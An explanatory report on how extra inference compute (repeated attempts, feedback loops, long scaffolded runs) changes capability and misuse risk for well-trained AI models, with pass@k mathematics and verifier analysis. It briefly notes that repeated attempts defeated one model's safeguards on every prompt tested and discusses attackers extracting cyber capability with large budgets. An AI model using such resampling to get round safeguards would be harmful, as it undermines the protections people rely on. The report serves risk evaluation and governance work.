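# Does Extra Inference Compute Add Risk When an AI Model Is Already Well Optimised for a Task?

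## What is being asked, and against which baseline

Inference scaling means getting better results from an AI model, without changing the model, by letting it compute for longer or more often on a problem. For example, users ask the same question many times and keep the answer that works, show the model its failed attempts and ask again, or let it run for days when it would ordinarily stop within an hour. This matters for safety because a developer may have measured a capability in one short attempt, while someone else can pay for many long ones. It is less clear how much extra compute improves results when the developer has already trained the model heavily on similar tasks.

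If a model solves a computer-security exercise in 76% of single attempts, allowing a hundred attempts can raise the success rate by at most 24 percentage points. If the attempts are independent, nearly all of that gain comes within the first few. Whether the gain makes a user more dangerous depends partly on whether they can retry. A user who can retry freely and see at once when an attempt has worked already had the capability, since they would usually succeed within a try or two. But a user attacking a live system may never get to make the other ninety-nine attempts, because one failure may alert the defenders. And if 76% is an average over many exercises, some of which the model fails every time, a hundred attempts may not solve those.

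### Training, inference and the moving border between them

In training, developers set a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is any use of the model with those numbers fixed. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) splits a model's development and use into three stages: pre-training, where the model learns to predict text; post-training, where developers refine it with feedback; and deployment, where people use it. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, so evaluators usually measure inference in tokens.

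Post-training feedback comes largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, the model develops habits that users once had to prompt for, such as checking its work or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

On its own, a model writes one reply and stops. To let it work for hours, developers and users wrap it in a scaffold, a program that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used a deliberately simple scaffold. On tasks that called for tools, the model could run commands and write code. It could submit an answer and then keep working towards a better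 one. When the record of its work grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The scaffold stopped the model when it reached its token budget, the total text it may read and write in one attempt.

Extra inference compute can be used internally or externally. Internal inference scaling is the longer reasoning that a model has learned to produce on its own before it answers. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe it as a loop in which the model's learned policy determines when to stop. External inference scaling is what someone arranges around the model, such as repeated attempts, revised prompts, resubmissions and long runs under a scaffold. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) offers a practical test, which is whether a method needs extra training. Long reasoning does, while the other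 methods work on an ordinary model without it.

The literature does not use "internal" and "external" consistently. *Test-Time Scaling with Reflective Generative Model* (2025) uses them nearly as this report does, with long reasoning as internal and search guided by a scoring model as external. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) counts even a hundred repeated attempts as internal, because every token still comes from the same frozen parameters and the same prompt. It counts scaling as external only when the model receives an observation from an outside instrument, such as a program that runs the model's code and reports the error. Classifying methods by where their information comes from helps explain why feedback can do things that repetition can't, but who controls the amount of compute matters more for risk. Developers decide, within limits, how long a model has learned to reason, while anyone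 with an account and some money can decide to run it a hundred times.

Even that border moves, because developers build external methods into later products. In 2022 researchers found that models did better when the prompt told them to work step by step. Developers then trained models on long worked solutions, and the instruction became mostly unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues describe how external scaling can produce such training data. In a method called STaR, the model generates solutions, a filter keeps the ones that reach the right answer, and the developer trains the model to imitate those. A user who samples many answers and keeps the correct one is doing the first half of this procedure. Developers have built scaffolds into products too. In *Position* (2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff on governing capability gains that don't come from the model, Goemans, Altman and colleagues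 note that standard tool use and prompting schemes are now ubiquitous. A method that counted as an addition two years ago may now be part of the ordinary product, so any claim about what external scaling adds needs a date and a product version.

### What "well optimised" can mean

In this report, a model is "well optimised" for a task if developers have trained it on tasks of that kind, usually by reinforcement learning. The phrase can't mean that no further effort can extract anything from the model, because extra computation would then add nothing by definition. A well-optimised model may have a lot left to gain or hardly anything, and experiments can measure how much. It may also score poorly, since a heavily trained model can still fail nine times in ten on hard enough tasks.

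This leaves "tasks of the kind in question" somewhat vague, and outsiders seldom know exactly what a developer trained on, so they have to infer it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that training favours skills whose results are easy to validate, especially coding, and that this is partly why AI has advanced faster in cybersecurity than in other dangerous fields. Software and cyber tasks are therefore the most reliable examples of tasks for which models are well optimised. Laboratory biology is a much weaker candidate, because checking a result may take weeks of lab work.

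### Fixing the starting point

The baseline is default use, which here means one attempt with the model's standard settings and a stated ordinary budget. The marginal capability gain is the rise in success rate over that baseline when the model has a stated larger external budget for the same tasks.

The ordinary token budget varies greatly between benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues collected the budgets that evaluators typically allow on public benchmarks and converted them to tokens. They arrived at about 16,000 for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. For SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software-engineering jobs, the upper end was about 16 million, a thousand times as much. A ten-million-token run is therefore far above the usual budget on HealthBench but below the upper end on SWE-Bench Pro. The usual budget has also changed over time. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard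 mathematics problems, it rose from 100,000 tokens to a million, so measuring gains from the older figure would credit external scaling with improvements that now belong to the default. The reasoning setting can also blur the baseline, since some products charge more for longer internal reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues therefore fixed that setting and increased only the outer budget.

Larger tasks can also be mistaken for inference scaling. A job that would take a person a month uses more tokens than one that would take an hour, even if the model puts no more effort into each step. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring the model's cost as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same work. Suppose a model costs $2 to run on a task worth $100 of human labour and $200 on one worth $10,000. The second run costs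 a hundred times as much, but it isn't inference scaling because the ratio is 2% both times. Spending $20 on the small task and succeeding more often would be inference scaling. An impressive week-long run is therefore weak evidence about external scaling until someone shows how the same model performs on the same task with a smaller budget.

### Two baselines for marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "marginal risk" to the debate over open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The paper defined it as the extent to which these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technology, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little marginal risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

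Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst first identifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The next steps are to present evidence of added risk, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses the same concept of added risk and finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

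That baseline is the world without the model, or without its open release. Measuring the risk added by extra computation requires a different baseline, which is default use of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines in their fourth step, even hypothetical ones, though they do not include default use among their examples.

The two comparisons fit together. Write H₀ for the expected harm in a world without the model, H₁ for the expected harm when people have the model and use it in the default way, and H₂ for the expected harm when they can also spend a large external budget on it. Then

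H₂ − H₀ = (H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁).

The first bracket is marginal risk in Kapoor and colleagues' sense, if the analyst assumes default use. The second is marginal risk as this report needs it. Either can be large while the other is close to zero. A model that writes working attack code at the first request may add a lot of risk, while a hundred further requests add almost none. Another model may do no better than existing tools in one attempt but surpass them after a week of continuous work, in which case all the added risk is in the second bracket. A developer deciding on a release should care about the sum, because users will choose their own compute budgets, and an evaluation that stops at default use measures only the first bracket.

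H stands for harm, which success rates do not measure. According to CSIS, a capability becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An increase in the success rate on an exercise from 76% to 99% may not weaken any constraint if the attacker's real obstacle is access, money or materials.

"Marginal" has one more ambiguity. Economists use it for the effect of the next unit, whereas the marginal capability gain defined above covers a whole budget range. Suppose success rises by five percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens. Going from one million to 100 million tokens then adds ten points, but the first extra million adds 1.5 points and another million at the top adds about 0.02. Somebody who looked only at that last step would call the extra computation worthless, despite the ten-point gain over the range.

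McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of a curve by comparing success at the full budget with success at half of it, and call growth weak when it falls below one point per tenfold increase. The curve in this example has not reached a plateau by that test, although each additional token raises success by less than the one before. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version of his report, Ord (2025) wrote that many techniques of the time did reach plateaus that no amount of computation could overcome, and that getting past them took substantial research.

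### The two positions

One position is that training has already captured most of the gain available from repeated use. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for searching and checking within a single attempt, which users once did from outside, so an outer loop mostly repeats work the model has already done. In direct support of this, McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of splitting a fixed budget over several independent attempts shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks they tested, though with only six models the trend is rough. Goemans and colleagues likewise expect simple additions to yield less as models become more broadly competent. They also consider a related objection, that the base model still limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve. They answer that more people may be able to reach a dangerous level even if the highest level stays the same.

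The other position is that better-trained models gain more from extra budget, because weak models lose track of long tasks or fail to recover from mistakes, and more tokens don't fix that. Goemans and colleagues observe that scaling inference did little for earlier models and that reinforcement learning made later ones more responsive to it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same change in security work, where frontier models since November 2025 have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. McFadyen and colleagues also found that, at large budgets, the newer models they tested usually scored higher and solved harder tasks.

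Both sides can cite the same study, which suggests that they are partly talking about different uses of compute. A hundred short attempts may take as much compute as one attempt a hundred times as long, and training could easily make the short attempts less useful and the long one more useful. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, reports that larger models gain more per token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models gain more on easier ones. It also finds that the largest useful budget grows over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. If that is right, two people could reach opposite conclusions and both be correct, because one is asking about the gain from the next token and the other about the gain from the whole useful budget.

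If training has absorbed the gains from extra inference compute, the performance gap between default use and a large budget should shrink with each generation of models. The gap should widen if training makes the extra compute more productive. The comparison has to use tasks that the newer model often fails. A model that already solves 95% of a test in one attempt can gain at most five points from a larger budget, and a shrinking gain on that test isn't evidence about tasks the model can't yet do.

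## Repeated attempts and the need to recognise success

The simplest way to use more inference compute on a trained model is to run it again on the same task. If nothing carries over between attempts, the benefit depends on how likely a single attempt is to succeed and on whether anyone can tell which attempts succeeded. Two models with nearly the same single-attempt score can gain very different amounts from a hundred attempts.

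### One task

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, another attempt after the first k helps only if those all failed and it succeeds, so it adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of at least one success. With p = 0.76, the first attempt adds 76 percentage points, the second 18, the third 4 and the fourth 1. With p = 0.02, each of the first few attempts adds almost 2 points, and the hundredth still adds about a quarter of a point. The chance of at least one success then passes 50% at the 35th attempt and reaches 87% at the hundredth.

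If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, going from one attempt to a hundred raises the success rate by (1 − p) − (1 − p)^100. The increase is largest at p ≈ 0.045, where the success rate rises from under 5% to 99%. At p = 0.0001 it reaches only 1%, and when the model nearly always solves the task, there is little room for improvement. Repetition therefore helps most on tasks that a model solves once in every few dozen tries.

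Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate pass@k from a batch of attempts. If a model makes N attempts at a task and C of them are correct, the standard estimate is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

where (N choose k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of N. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain no correct attempt. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used this formula, which they credit to a 2021 paper on code-writing models by Mark Chen and colleagues. It is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many batches. The obvious shortcut, putting C/N in place of p, gives results that are too low on average. With one success in ten attempts, for instance, the shortcut puts pass@5 at 41% and the unbiased formula puts it at 50%.

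The formula works only for k up to N, and it returns zero for every k when the batch contains no success. If p = 0.001, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, yet 5,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The model may therefore be able to do the task even when the estimate is zero, though a run of failures puts an upper bound on p.

### Many tasks of unequal difficulty

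A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks, so the share left unsolved is the average of (1 − p)^k. That average depends on how p varies from task to task. A convenient description is the Beta distribution, in which the density of tasks at success rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). A small value of a piles up tasks near p = 0, and a small value of b piles them up near p = 1. Integrating over the distribution gives

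unsolved share after k attempts = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large k this is close to a constant times k^(−a). The parameter b affects only the constant, while a alone sets how fast the unsolved share falls.

In the simplest case, where a = b = 1, all values of p are equally common and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave 9% of tasks unsolved and a hundred leave 1%. With a = 0.35, progress at large k is much slower. Making ten times as many attempts still leaves 45% of the unsolved tasks unsolved, and halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts.

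A model given k attempts solves nearly every task whose success rate per attempt is well above 1/k. After a thousand attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with success rates around one in a thousand or lower. The number of such tasks limits the gain from further attempts, even though they barely affect the single-attempt score.

Two hypothetical models illustrate this. Model A has p = 0.95 on 80% of a benchmark's tasks and p = 0 on the other 20%. Model B is the same except that it has p = 0.02 on that 20%.

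| Attempts per task | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 83.7% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 97.3% |
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 100.0% |

One attempt at each of 500 tasks would produce about 380 successes for Model A and 382 for Model B, a difference far smaller than the random variation between runs. An evaluator who reported only pass@1 would therefore rate the models as equal. But allowing a hundred attempts per task instead of one raises Model A's success rate by four percentage points and Model B's by twenty-one. Ten attempts at each of the hard tasks would reveal this difference, because Model B would solve about 18% of them and Model A none.

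Even a test with a hundred attempts per task can miss what a model could do with more. A model with p = 0.0002 on the hard fifth would score 80.4% on that test, hardly distinguishable from Model A, but would reach 97% at 10,000 attempts. The risk then depends more on whether someone can afford 10,000 attempts than on the evaluator's results.

### From a scaling law to a spread of difficulty

In 2024, when users and developers usually gave a model one attempt at a problem, Brown and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, they made up to 250 attempts per issue and used each project's own tests to check the fixes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%.

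Much weaker models gained even more in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on a sample of MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. Some of Pythia-160M's gain may come from lucky guesses, since the check covered only the final answer. No Pythia model solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

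Repetition could also be cheaper than buying a better model. With the same scaffold, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o resolved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51. These are 2024 prices, but the comparison shows why a low score in one attempt is a poor measure of a cheap model's usefulness to someone with a reliable test.

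Brown and colleagues found that their curves often followed a simple formula, in which the logarithm of the share of problems solved is roughly a power of the number of attempts. They called this an inference scaling law, but noted that it was less exact than the laws for training and fitted one model's results on formal proofs poorly. Curves for models of the same family had similar shapes, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis, so raising the share solved from one given level to another took roughly the same multiple of attempts for each model.

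Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, imagined a model that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, with a failure probability that varies between tasks according to a Beta distribution. This is the calculation above with failure in place of success, so his parameter β plays the role of a. Fits to Brown and colleagues' data put β at around 0.35 and the other parameter between 2 and 20. These values imply an average success rate per attempt of roughly 2% to 15%, so the tasks were hard for the models concerned. Levi also multiplied the whole curve by a ceiling, since a real model may never solve some tasks.

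For any single task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. But the score on the whole benchmark improves only as a power law, which is far slower. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to explain this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Using Brown and colleagues' data on Pythia models and 128 MATH problems, they confirmed that each problem followed its own exponential curve and the average followed a power law.

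The power law comes from the many tasks with p near 0. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the benchmark follows a power law with exponent a if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of tasks near zero behaves like p^(a−1). The Beta distribution is one of several that can meet this condition. Without this concentration of tasks near zero, the power law disappears. In data on attempts to bypass models' safeguards, one model's safeguards failed on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

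A scaling law measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another, because the exponent depends on both the model and the tasks chosen. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws turn up partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers prefer to report interesting patterns. An attacker's tasks needn't have the same spread. If every remaining step in a harmful project has a 5% chance of success per attempt, a hundred attempts at each will complete almost all of them, whatever the exponent on a public benchmark. If an essential step has no chance of success, more attempts won't complete the project.

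Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞*, controlled task difficulty by generating school-level arithmetic problems that need a chosen number of operations. They scored each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against number of operations, stopping where accuracy fell below 5%. When they let small Qwen and Llama models make repeated attempts, the score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts (R² above 0.99), so each doubling of the attempts added about the same number of points.

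Their other results suggest why. As problems got longer, accuracy fell along an S-shaped curve, whose far end is close to exponential decline. If each added operation cuts p by a constant factor, doubling the number of attempts lets a model solve problems that are longer by a fixed number of operations. For example, ten times the budget might raise the limit from 15 operations to 20, and another tenfold increase might raise it from 20 to 25. For problems well beyond the new limit, p is still too small for repetition to matter, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' observation that the benefit faded on harder problems. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), which treats reasoning as a random walk through a network of skills, also derives accuracy that grows linearly with the logarithm of compute.

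### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

Evaluators can seldom run 10,000 attempts per task, so the practical use of these results is forecasting. The usual method was to plot pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that this works badly. The plotted points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. The data may not follow a power law, and even if they eventually do, the early part of the curve may follow a different power law from the later part.

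Suppose the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. For small k the first term dominates and progress looks fast, with 15% of tasks unsolved after ten attempts. On log-log axes, a straight line through the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.05% will be unsolved after 10,000. The true figure is 1.6%, about thirty times as much, because the second term shrinks more slowly and dominates by then. The forecast here overstates what a large budget can do, but a different mixture of tasks could produce the opposite error.

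Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of difficulty directly. They record how many attempts the model made at each task and how many succeeded, find the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely, and calculate pass@k from it. They also make the next attempt on whichever task looks hardest, because knowing whether a task has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75 adds almost nothing to an estimate of pass@1000. If evaluators knew each p in advance, the best allocation for one simple estimator would give the most attempts to tasks with p = 1/(2k), which for pass@100 means tasks solved on average once in 200 attempts.

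The paper tested the method by comparing its forecasts with results from 10,000 real attempts per problem. Given a much smaller budget, the method did as well as or better than earlier methods on every model and budget tested. The benefit of the sampling rule was hard to isolate on real data, but the rule gave large improvements on some artificial datasets, especially those with many easy tasks and a few very hard ones.

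The remaining weakness for safety work is that a Beta distribution excludes tasks with p exactly zero. If we fitted one to Model A's results, we would treat the hard fifth of tasks as merely very difficult and forecast that the model would solve some of them with a large enough budget. The same forecast might be about right for Model B. Better statistics can reduce the error from tasks where a model sometimes succeeds, but they can't show whether a task it has always failed is hard or impossible for it.

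The models have also changed. Most of the early curves come from Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia, which date from before developers trained models heavily to reason at length, and whose single-attempt scores left plenty of room for repetition to help. The earlier work is therefore compatible with the 2026 finding by McFadyen and colleagues that newer models benefit less from splitting a fixed budget into separate attempts. Training may greatly change the spread of p, even though the formula for pass@k is the same for any model. Researchers should therefore remeasure the exponent of 0.35, which was fitted to models from 2024, before applying it to a frontier model today.

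### Recognising the attempt that worked

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if no one could identify which one. To use the correct attempt, users need a verifier, which is a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. A proof checker does this for formal mathematics without accepting wrong proofs. Software tests are less reliable because wrong code can pass them.

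Suppose correct answers always pass the verifier and wrong ones pass at rate f. A user keeps trying and takes the first answer that passes. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways. It yields a correct answer with probability p, a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)f, or a rejection, after which the user starts again. Rejections don't change the odds between the other outcomes, so the accepted answer is right with probability

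p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the accepted answer is right 69% of the time. With p = 0.01 and the same verifier, it is right only 17% of the time. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger budget makes it more likely that some answer passes but doesn't change the probability that the accepted answer is correct.

When successes are rare, the verifier therefore has to be very strict. If p = 0.01, it can pass no more than about one wrong answer in 900 for nine in ten accepted answers to be correct. With f = 0.05, Model B's success rate at a hundred attempts drops from 97% to 86%, because most of the answers accepted on its hard tasks are wrong. Model A would also produce an accepted answer on nearly all of its hard tasks, but all of those answers would be wrong. If the verifier instead sometimes rejects correct answers, the user can usually compensate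 by making more attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with a few tests, and other researchers had written extended versions with many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a solution was correct. They collected at least 200 solutions from each model for each HumanEval exercise and 50 for each MBPP exercise, then counted how many solutions passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

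Weaker models produced more of these false successes, and the share of passing solutions that were wrong rose almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy fell. For several models, this share was so high that even an unlimited number of attempts could not bring them up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. In one typical failure, a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list also converted them to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

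They then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does damage. A correct accepted answer earned one point, a wrong accepted answer lost between zero and eight points, and accepting no answer scored zero. The computation used did not count against the score. With a four-point penalty for wrong answers, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

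Later attempts are worse on average than earlier ones, even though the model has no memory of the earlier ones. The reason is again that tasks vary in difficulty. In Stroebl and colleagues' simplified description of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time per attempt, while 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests pass a quarter of wrong answers. An accepted answer is therefore right 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% on a hard one. The chance that the task is easy falls from 58% before the first attempt to 17% after one rejection, because answers to easy tasks are seldom rejected. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, even a second attempt does more harm than good on average.

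These numbers come from small exercises and models that are now old. Stroebl and colleagues also found that much of the effect came from exercises with especially poor tests, so an average f can mislead in the same way as an average p. For some models, including the Code Llama family, false successes accumulated more slowly, which made more attempts worthwhile when errors did little harm. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from repetition on HumanEval, though it had little room to improve. The general point still holds, because it follows from the formula whenever f is above zero.

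The consequences of a false success depend on how the user can test candidates. A user who can test a program on their own machine loses only time when a candidate fails. If the first real test is on a live target, the user has to act on answers that may be wrong.

Faulty tests can also make repeated attempts look more or less effective in research than they are. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution, so a wrong fix could pass by chance. Their results were similar when they removed those issues. They also found that, of 122 programming contest problems with known correct solutions in Python, 35 had tests that rejected at least one correct solution.

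### Votes and judges

Without tests or a proof checker, users can use majority voting, which means taking the answer the model gives most often. This can improve reliability on tasks the model usually gets right, but it is unlikely to select the rare correct answers that raise pass@k.

If 40% of a model's answers are correct and the other 60% are scattered over many different mistakes, a vote over many attempts will almost always pick the right answer, although a single attempt would fail 60% of the time. But if 30% are correct and 40% share the same mistake, the vote will almost always be wrong, while a single attempt would be right 30% of the time. As votes are added, the outcome on each task approaches certain success or certain failure, depending on whether the most common answer is correct, and after that extra votes change nothing. Voting is also poorly suited to work such as long programs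 or essays, where no two answers are identical.

Brown and colleagues measured the gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. To select an answer, they tried majority voting, a reward model (a separate model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. The method that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 attempts, all three methods failed to select a correct answer on more than half the problems, although the model had produced one for nearly all of them.

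Brown and colleagues checked the written reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier, school-level problems and found it sound in over 90% of cases, including on problems the model rarely solved. The correct answers were therefore not simply lucky guesses, and a better judge would have had sound reasoning to help identify them. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, whose theory covers both voting and choosing the best of several answers, point out that reinforcement learning now lets one model generate and evaluate answers without a separately trained verifier.

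A model judge can be used on many more kinds of task, but it is still an imperfect verifier with its own f. If it shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, it will tend to accept the mistakes that model makes most often. The reward model in Brown and colleagues' experiment is several generations old, so its poor results are weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would judge. They do show why a high pass@k on an unverifiable task is only an upper limit on what a user could get out of the model. Any claim about the benefit of repeated attempts on such a task needs an error rate for the judge, measured on the same kind of task.

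### When attempts are not independent

The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts are independent, which holds for fresh samples from an unchanged model with the same prompt and task. Confusion arises when the formula is applied to a success rate averaged across tasks. If Model A fails once on a task drawn at random, the chance that its second attempt succeeds is 16%, well below its average of 76%, because five-sixths of its failures come from the tasks it can never solve. An analyst who put the average into the formula would predict 99.7% success after four attempts, when the true figure is 80%.

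Attempts are dependent when they share something that affects the outcome. Suppose a model can read an ambiguous instruction in two equally likely ways, with a 20% chance of success under one reading and none under the other. If it chooses a reading afresh each time, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and at least one success in a hundred attempts is almost certain. If the wording or an earlier plan fixes the same reading for all hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success is only about 50%. A shared faulty tool or misleading document would have the same effect.

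Levi describes this with an effective number of attempts,

1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ),

where κ measures how quickly attempts stop adding anything new. If κ = 0, every attempt counts in full. If κ = 1, a thousand attempts are worth about seven and a half independent ones. If κ = 2, no number of attempts is ever worth more than 1.65. He found correlations of this general kind in a small image-generating model trained on 400 pictures of clothing, which is some distance from a language model writing code.

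Levi's two explanations, a spread of difficulty and correlated attempts, both fit the curves from Brown and colleagues reasonably well, so it is impossible to tell from a pass@k curve alone which one is limiting a model. The difference matters when deciding how to spend a budget, because a different prompt or a second model may help a great deal if attempts keep repeating the same mistake, but may not if the task is simply very hard for the model. Brown and colleagues varied attempts only through the randomness of the model's output, and they expected more deliberate variety to improve their results.

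Dependence between attempts can also help the user. For example, a second attempt that begins with the error message from the first may be more likely to succeed. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which the model sees its earlier failures, because the chance of success, p, then changes from one attempt to the next.

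## Feeding failures back: revised prompts, resubmission and retried steps

After a failure, a user can show the model what went wrong and ask it to try again instead of starting afresh. The feedback may be a single word, a score or a full error report. Before the next attempt, the user or the model may revise the answer, the prompt or the scaffold.

Because each attempt now depends on the ones before it, the formula for pass@k no longer applies. Write pⱼ for the chance that attempt j succeeds when all earlier attempts have failed. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

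1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

Suppose the first attempt has a 20% chance of success. With three independent attempts at those odds, at least one would succeed 49% of the time. If feedback raises the chance to 30% on the second attempt and 40% on the third, the loop succeeds 66% of the time. If the model keeps returning to its first idea, and the chance falls to 10% and then 5%, the loop succeeds only 32% of the time, and the user would do better to start afresh.

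Loops also take more compute to measure. The standard estimate of pass@k relies on regrouping attempts, but an evaluator can't regroup the attempts in a loop because their order is fixed, and so has to run several complete loops on each task.

### Repetition, lost context and abandoned answers

Feedback often makes models less inventive. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with chains in which the model saw its earlier solutions. It used 30 competition mathematics questions and 167 programming problems, with models from the Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Independent attempts did better than chains with the same number of solutions, even when the chains included error messages from tests.

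They tested three explanations, and the evidence favoured the one that models explore less once they have seen an earlier answer. Models that had seen one reasoned for much less time and produced more similar solutions. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth solutions, although the same test kept failing. Another explanation was that independent attempts won only because the researchers took a vote or picked the best one, but applying the same selection to the chains did not close the gap. The last was that longer prompts confused the models, but adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the programming problems at 61% to 63%. These experiments ended before September 2025, so they don't cover the latest models.

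McFadyen and colleagues (2026) guarded against such loops by stopping a run when a separate model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent.

A model may also find a correct answer and then abandon it. Gu and colleagues saw this in programming chains, and McFadyen and colleagues saw it on HealthBench when models were not told whether they were right. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, models that reached a correct answer kept it. Unless users have a verifier that lets them stop at the first success, they may end up with a worse answer than one the model gave earlier.

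In a long loop, the scaffold's summary of older work may omit a failed approach, which the model may then try again. But keeping everything isn't necessarily better, since Gu and colleagues found that models did slightly better when they saw only their latest solution than when they saw all their solutions.

### Correction with and without an outside signal

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) cites later studies with similar results in both planning and reasoning.

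More recent results depend heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside information. On logic problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, this removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, for example, rose from 76% to 94%. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

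The strongest models in the study gained less. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves during their internal reasoning. They compared the revised answer only with the first one, so their results don't show whether a second independent attempt would have helped as much.

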